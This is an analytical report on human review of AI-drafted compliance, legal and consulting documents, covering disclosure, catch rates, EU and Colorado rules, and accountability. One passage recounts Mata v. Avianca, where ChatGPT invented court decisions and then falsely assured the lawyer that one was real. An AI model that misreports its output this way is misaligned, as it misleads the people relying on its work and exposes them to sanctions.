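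These cases show that a respected name can keep false statements credible for months. The Canadian report was public for half a year before the *Independent* published its findings, and KPMG's for about eight months. The cases can't show how often reviewed documents contain errors, because nobody has counted the same firms' sound reports. They also provide little evidence about audits, which follow stricter procedures than marketing reports.

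The people who exposed the errors often had knowledge that the firms' reviewers lacked or did not use. Tomblin Murphy knew what she had written, and UBS knew how it used AI. Most of the errors were invented facts, which are the easiest kind of error to prove. An omission or a misapplied rule in the same reports would probably not have made the news.

Much compliance work, such as filing suspicious activity reports (SARs), is confidential, so the public can't check it for errors. A bank's clean public record may therefore reflect a good review process or errors that never came to light.

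### Does it pay to disclose?

Organisations disagree about whether to tell readers that they used AI and how they reviewed the result. Supporters argue that openness builds trust over time, which Verdict describes as a common view in the ethical AI movement. Critics reply that disclosure reduces trust immediately and so gives firms a reason to conceal what they do.

The evidence is better for the immediate loss of trust after disclosure, which Schilke and Reimann found in their experiments. Their experiments also provide the best argument for disclosure, because trust fell further when someone else revealed the use of AI. A firm that stays silent therefore risks a larger loss. Suppose that disclosure reduces a client's trust by 18 percent and exposure reduces it by 36 percent, a figure invented for the example. Silence then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one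 half. If the chance is 10 percent, the average loss is 3.6 percent.

This supports the critics' fear, at least for a firm that looks at one document at a time. A firm that publishes many reports has to weigh the combined risk, because one exposure can damage its whole reputation. If each report has a 2 percent chance of exposure, a firm that publishes about 35 is more likely than not to be exposed at least once. Confidential filings are much less likely to be exposed, so the temptation to stay silent is greater.

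Schilke and Reimann argue that the penalty for disclosing AI use encourages concealment and punishes those who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good. That is a plausible inference, but the experiments measured what readers thought, not whether firms hid their use of AI as a result. The consultancy cases don't settle the question either, because those firms got into trouble for false statements, and the damage done by the errors can't be separated from the damage done by the use of AI.

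The claim that openness about AI use helps over time is largely untested. None of the experiments described here followed the same readers for months or years, and the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* does not establish whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

Supporters of disclosure can show that many readers want it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles, about two thirds of the participants preferred detailed disclosures, which also confirmed that human editors had overseen the text. Most of the others wanted a single line with details available on request. But the study concludes that there is a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news. Several of the Consult groups also worried that telling the public about the tool might put people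 off.

A rule requiring everyone to disclose AI use would stop firms from gaining an advantage by staying silent, and some laws already require labels. But disclosure would still reduce trust, because Schilke and Reimann found this effect whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary.

Firms could also disclose what their reviewers did. A sceptical reader is right to give "reviewed by a human" little weight, because it could describe a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors or one who signs without reading. A client can test a more specific claim, such as "two employees opened every cited source", by asking for the records. If Deloitte's staff had opened every cited source, they would have found the invented papers.

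A useful experiment would give auditors or bank examiners a mix of accurate documents and documents with planted errors. Some of the documents would carry no statement about review, some a bare sign-off, and some a description of the checks and their results. The experiment would measure whether a statement helps readers tell the accurate documents from the faulty ones or only makes them believe both kinds more.

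## What do regulators demand of the reviewer, and who answers for an escaped error?

Most rules on human review specify who must approve a document and what that person must know, but few deal with how many errors the person finds.

### The person who signs

FINRA requires a principal to approve most retail communications before use, though it has proposed relaxing this rule. The rule sets no method or minimum time for the check, so a principal who opens every source leaves the same record as one who skims the page.

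In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that it rests on a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and ChatGPT invented several court decisions. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

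Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for what its lawyers sign. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures against invented citations.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on AI-invented material. By November 2025 it held more than 500 decisions. Many of the people involved were representing themselves, and courts did not always impose a penalty, so the total is not a count of careless lawyers. The database also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Lawyers have a strong motive to look up their opponents' citations, but no opposing side checks a SAR.

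When AI drafts have led to penalties or warnings, the AI's user has had to answer for the drafts. For example, FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea, a drug maker whose AI agent "never told" it about a requirement, and held the company responsible for its documents.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

Annex 22, the European Union's 2025 draft guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing, would keep generative AI out of critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, qualified and trained staff would have to make sure the outputs are fit for purpose.

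According to ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, when a model informs a person's decision, the manufacturer should monitor that person's training and consistent performance as it would for any manual process, and keep records. If the process is critical enough or the model has had little testing, someone may have to review every output.

Of the rules described here, the requirement to monitor performance comes closest to requiring a known catch rate. Drug makers can already measure this rate for staff who inspect filled vials by giving them test sets that include known defects. A manufacturer could test reviewers of AI drafts the same way, by adding known errors to the drafts.

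The ban on generative AI in critical uses may not last. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* page, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, after a consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI models. EMA asked experts what human oversight a manufacturer would still need if it had automated safeguards, and whether that oversight would ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

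According to an interview in Cell & Gene (2026), the drafting group has to decide whether the text's requirements should depend on a model's impact on the product rather than on whether its outputs are predictable. IntuitionLabs, a technology supplier to the drug industry, noted after the workshop that the draft was still not final in the summer of 2026.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, according to McClune (2026) in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*.

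Both articles cover what overseers can do, but neither sets a share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In the Accenture experiment, people who caught many errors and people who caught few reported almost the same level of awareness.

Many drafting tools fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, but the credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Even in a listed area, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Article 14 would therefore usually not apply to a tool that only drafts SARs or manufacturing procedures.

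### When review earns an exemption

Some laws waive another duty if a human has reviewed the AI's output. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which applies from August 2, 2026, requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

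The labelling exemption does not affect SARs, which are confidential, but it could matter for a bank's public report on climate risk. Firms benefit from it because readers tend to trust a text less when they learn that AI helped write it. A firm can get the exemption without showing that the review found anything. A consulting report with invented sources could probably qualify if someone had reviewed it and the firm took editorial responsibility. The firm would still have to answer for the false statements, but readers would have had no label warning them that AI had helped write the report.

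California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, make more specific demands of the reviewer. They apply only when a business uses a system's output without human involvement to make significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

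A signature alone would fail this test. But a business that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to overstate its reviewers' role, and an outsider would need evidence to challenge its account.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado requires the organisation to provide the evidence. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. The Colorado Attorney General adopted detailed rules for the Act on November 19, 2026.

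Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text and explains what it means for hiring. If an AI system produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a candidate and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this by showing that the person who decided

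- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to carry out that review, and
- had the necessary expertise in the subject.

A decision that went against the AI's output also counts as evidence. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, though the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. An employer whose manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else does not have that defence.

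An earlier version offered a stricter alternative. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two standards. Under the first, an employer could show that the person had recorded an independent judgement before the AI's output became available, or had never seen that output. The department chose the second, which relied on the person's independent review, authority and understanding of the subject.

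A judgement saved before the score appeared is more direct evidence of an independent view, because it cannot have come from the score. Proof that a manager had the files, the time and the authority shows only that the manager could have formed such a view. However, requiring a saved judgement would have made many employers change their software, whereas they can meet the second standard by documenting a process they already have.

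The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to an October version in which the presumption applied only if the decision matched the AI's output. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The Chamber has a fair point that agreement alone doesn't prove influence. If a system and a person each get 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions right, and their errors are independent, they will agree 82 percent of the time even if neither influences the other.

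Crenshaw also argues that the presumption weakens the incentive to review. This is less convincing, since a documented review rebuts the presumption. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, seeing the score triggers the presumption, whether or not the decision matches the score. This avoids penalising agreement with the score but brings more decisions under the presumption.

If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, it must tell a rejected candidate what part the AI played, and the candidate can ask for a person to review the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, says that where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the employer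 must protect the reviewer from retaliation.

Both the August draft and the adopted rules prohibit AI assistance in this second review. Reviewers can be tempted to use it anyway. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

The presumption determines whether the law covers a system and doesn't establish that anyone discriminated. Staney adds that the rules had been adopted but weren't final in early December, that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and that organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

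Most compliance drafting falls outside the Colorado law. The statute excludes tools used "solely" to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review of administrative processing. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* also lists anti-money-laundering controls among the exclusions. A system that drafts a report and also recommends closing the customer's account does more than draft, and the August rules give a closed bank account as an example of a decision that requires a notice. A bank would then have to determine whether the anti-money-laundering exclusion covers that recommendation.

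For SARs, then, Colorado's list is useful mainly as a model of what evidence to keep.

### Is a person in every loop the right demand?

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

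There is a good argument for that view. Under a rule that a person must approve every draft, the hypothetical bank could comply whether its reviewers let through 8 of the 80 errors or all of them. If the bank had to answer for the errors, it could choose whichever control removed the most, such as links to account records or a better model.

But accountability for results depends on somebody discovering them. Suppose an escaped error creates 600 minutes of work for the bank, as in the earlier example, but only when a regulator notices it, which happens once in a hundred cases. Each escaped error then creates 6 minutes of work on average, less than the 10 minutes it takes to repair one. A bank that considered only its own workload would check nothing. Accountability alone therefore works better for public documents than for confidential filings, where a rule that requires review may be the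 only reason anyone reads the draft.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are unable to provide the oversight they expect. It also argues that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because the presence of a person makes a tool seem safe enough to use. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it.

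EMA faces this problem with Annex 22. Suppose a regulator would tolerate errors in 1 percent of one type of production record, and a model gets 8 percent wrong. Reviewers would have to catch 87.5 percent of the defective records to meet that limit. If they caught only a third, as the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages did, 5.3 percent of the records would still be wrong. If the regulator had allowed the model only because people would review its output, that decision would have led to more errors than a ban, unless staff writing the records themselves made just as many.

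Green's objection is weaker when an organisation would use the tool with or without a reviewer. Even a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors would then remove about 27 of the hypothetical bank's 80, provided that readers don't check less carefully because a reviewer has signed off.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame for a failure protects the technology and its owners, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

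An analyst who approves AI drafts could end up in the same position. The analyst's name is on the report, while the people who chose the model, set the workload and decided what the review screen shows may not appear in the file.

### Would a named approver check more?

Defenders of sign-off can reply that people who expect blame have a reason to check. In the earlier model, reviewers who bore little of the loss from an escaped error checked nothing, while those who took all of it into account spent about 11 minutes on each draft and missed few errors.

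A signature can bring about that change only if reviewers have the 11 minutes. The hypothetical bank's two reviewers had three minutes for each of the month's 4,000 drafts, and signing the reports would not give them more time. If they spent 11 minutes on each draft, they would finish about 1,100 a month and leave 2,900 waiting, some of them past the filing deadline.

Reviewers also need enough knowledge to use the time well. Fear of blame might make them look up a rule they are unsure of, but not one they have never heard of. Even qualified people can lack the knowledge when they need it, as most of the physicians did in missing the child's ketoacidosis. Colorado's August draft deals with this by requiring reviewers to understand the subject to a degree that matches the harm the decision could do.

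Authority to refuse is harder to judge from outside, because nearly every procedure grants it on paper. McClune argues that oversight systems penalise the person who overrides the AI. This could happen without any ill will. A manager notices the delay from a rejected draft the same day, but sees no sign of the false statement that the rejection prevented. A reviewer whose targets count completed drafts will learn to put avoiding delays ahead of stopping false statements. The simplest test is to ask when a reviewer last refused to sign, and what happened to the draft and to the reviewer afterwards.

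When reviewers lack time, knowledge or authority, naming them as responsible provides someone to blame but removes few errors, as Elish describes. It is better to hold responsible someone who can change those conditions. The UK's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms offers one way to do this by assigning each major area of a bank to a named senior manager. Regulators can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A manager who gave reviewers three minutes per draft would have to explain why that was reasonable.

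The two approaches can work together. An analyst can be accountable for whether a particular report matches the file, and the senior manager for whether analysts have a realistic chance of detecting a mismatch.

### Records an outsider can check

When a consumer requests a review, Colorado's August draft would require the organisation to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, and the evidence available to the reviewer. The record would also have to show what the reviewer could learn about the system's purpose, limits and inputs, show whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output, and include a written justification. The reasons given to the consumer would have to refer to the particular evidence, not just repeat the system's general logic.

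A compliance team could keep the same records for its drafts and add some that Colorado does not require. The table shows what an examiner could learn from each.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's name, training and authority | A qualified person was responsible | Whether that person read the draft |
| Start and approval times, with the day's workload | Whether there was enough time to check | How the reviewer used the time |
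| Source files opened during the review | The evidence was on the screen | Whether the reviewer compared it with the draft |
| Reviewer's view, saved before the draft appeared | The view did not come from the draft | Whether the view was right |
| AI draft, final text and edits | What the reviewer changed | Which errors remained |
| Written reasons that refer to the evidence | The approval fits this particular case | Whether the reviewer or an AI wrote them |
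| Refusals and what followed | Reviewers could say no | Whether they refused the right drafts |
| Results of tests with seeded errors | The catch rate for the planted errors | The catch rate for other kinds of error |

Most of these records are better evidence of a sham review than of a good one. An analyst who approved 60 long narratives in an hour clearly didn't check them against the accounts. But if each narrative was open for 12 minutes, the analyst may have been checking payments or answering email, and the time alone doesn't show which.

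The number of edits can be misleading in a similar way, because reviewers would log 48 corrections whether they caught 60 percent of 80 errors or a third of 144.

An organisation can also produce records just to have them. If decisions against the AI count as evidence of independence, as they do in Colorado, a manager might ask staff to overrule it occasionally. A compliance team might similarly make unnecessary edits, each of which could introduce an error into a sound draft.

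To learn about the errors themselves, an examiner has to check reports against the evidence, for example by choosing 50 filed reports at random and comparing every statement with the bank's records. The chance of finding no defective report among the 50 would be less than 2 percent if the hypothetical bank's reviewers had signed all 1,000 drafts without reading them, and about 20 percent if they had caught 60 percent of the errors. A sample with no defective reports would therefore be good evidence against blind signing, but it would not show that the reviewers catch nearly everything.
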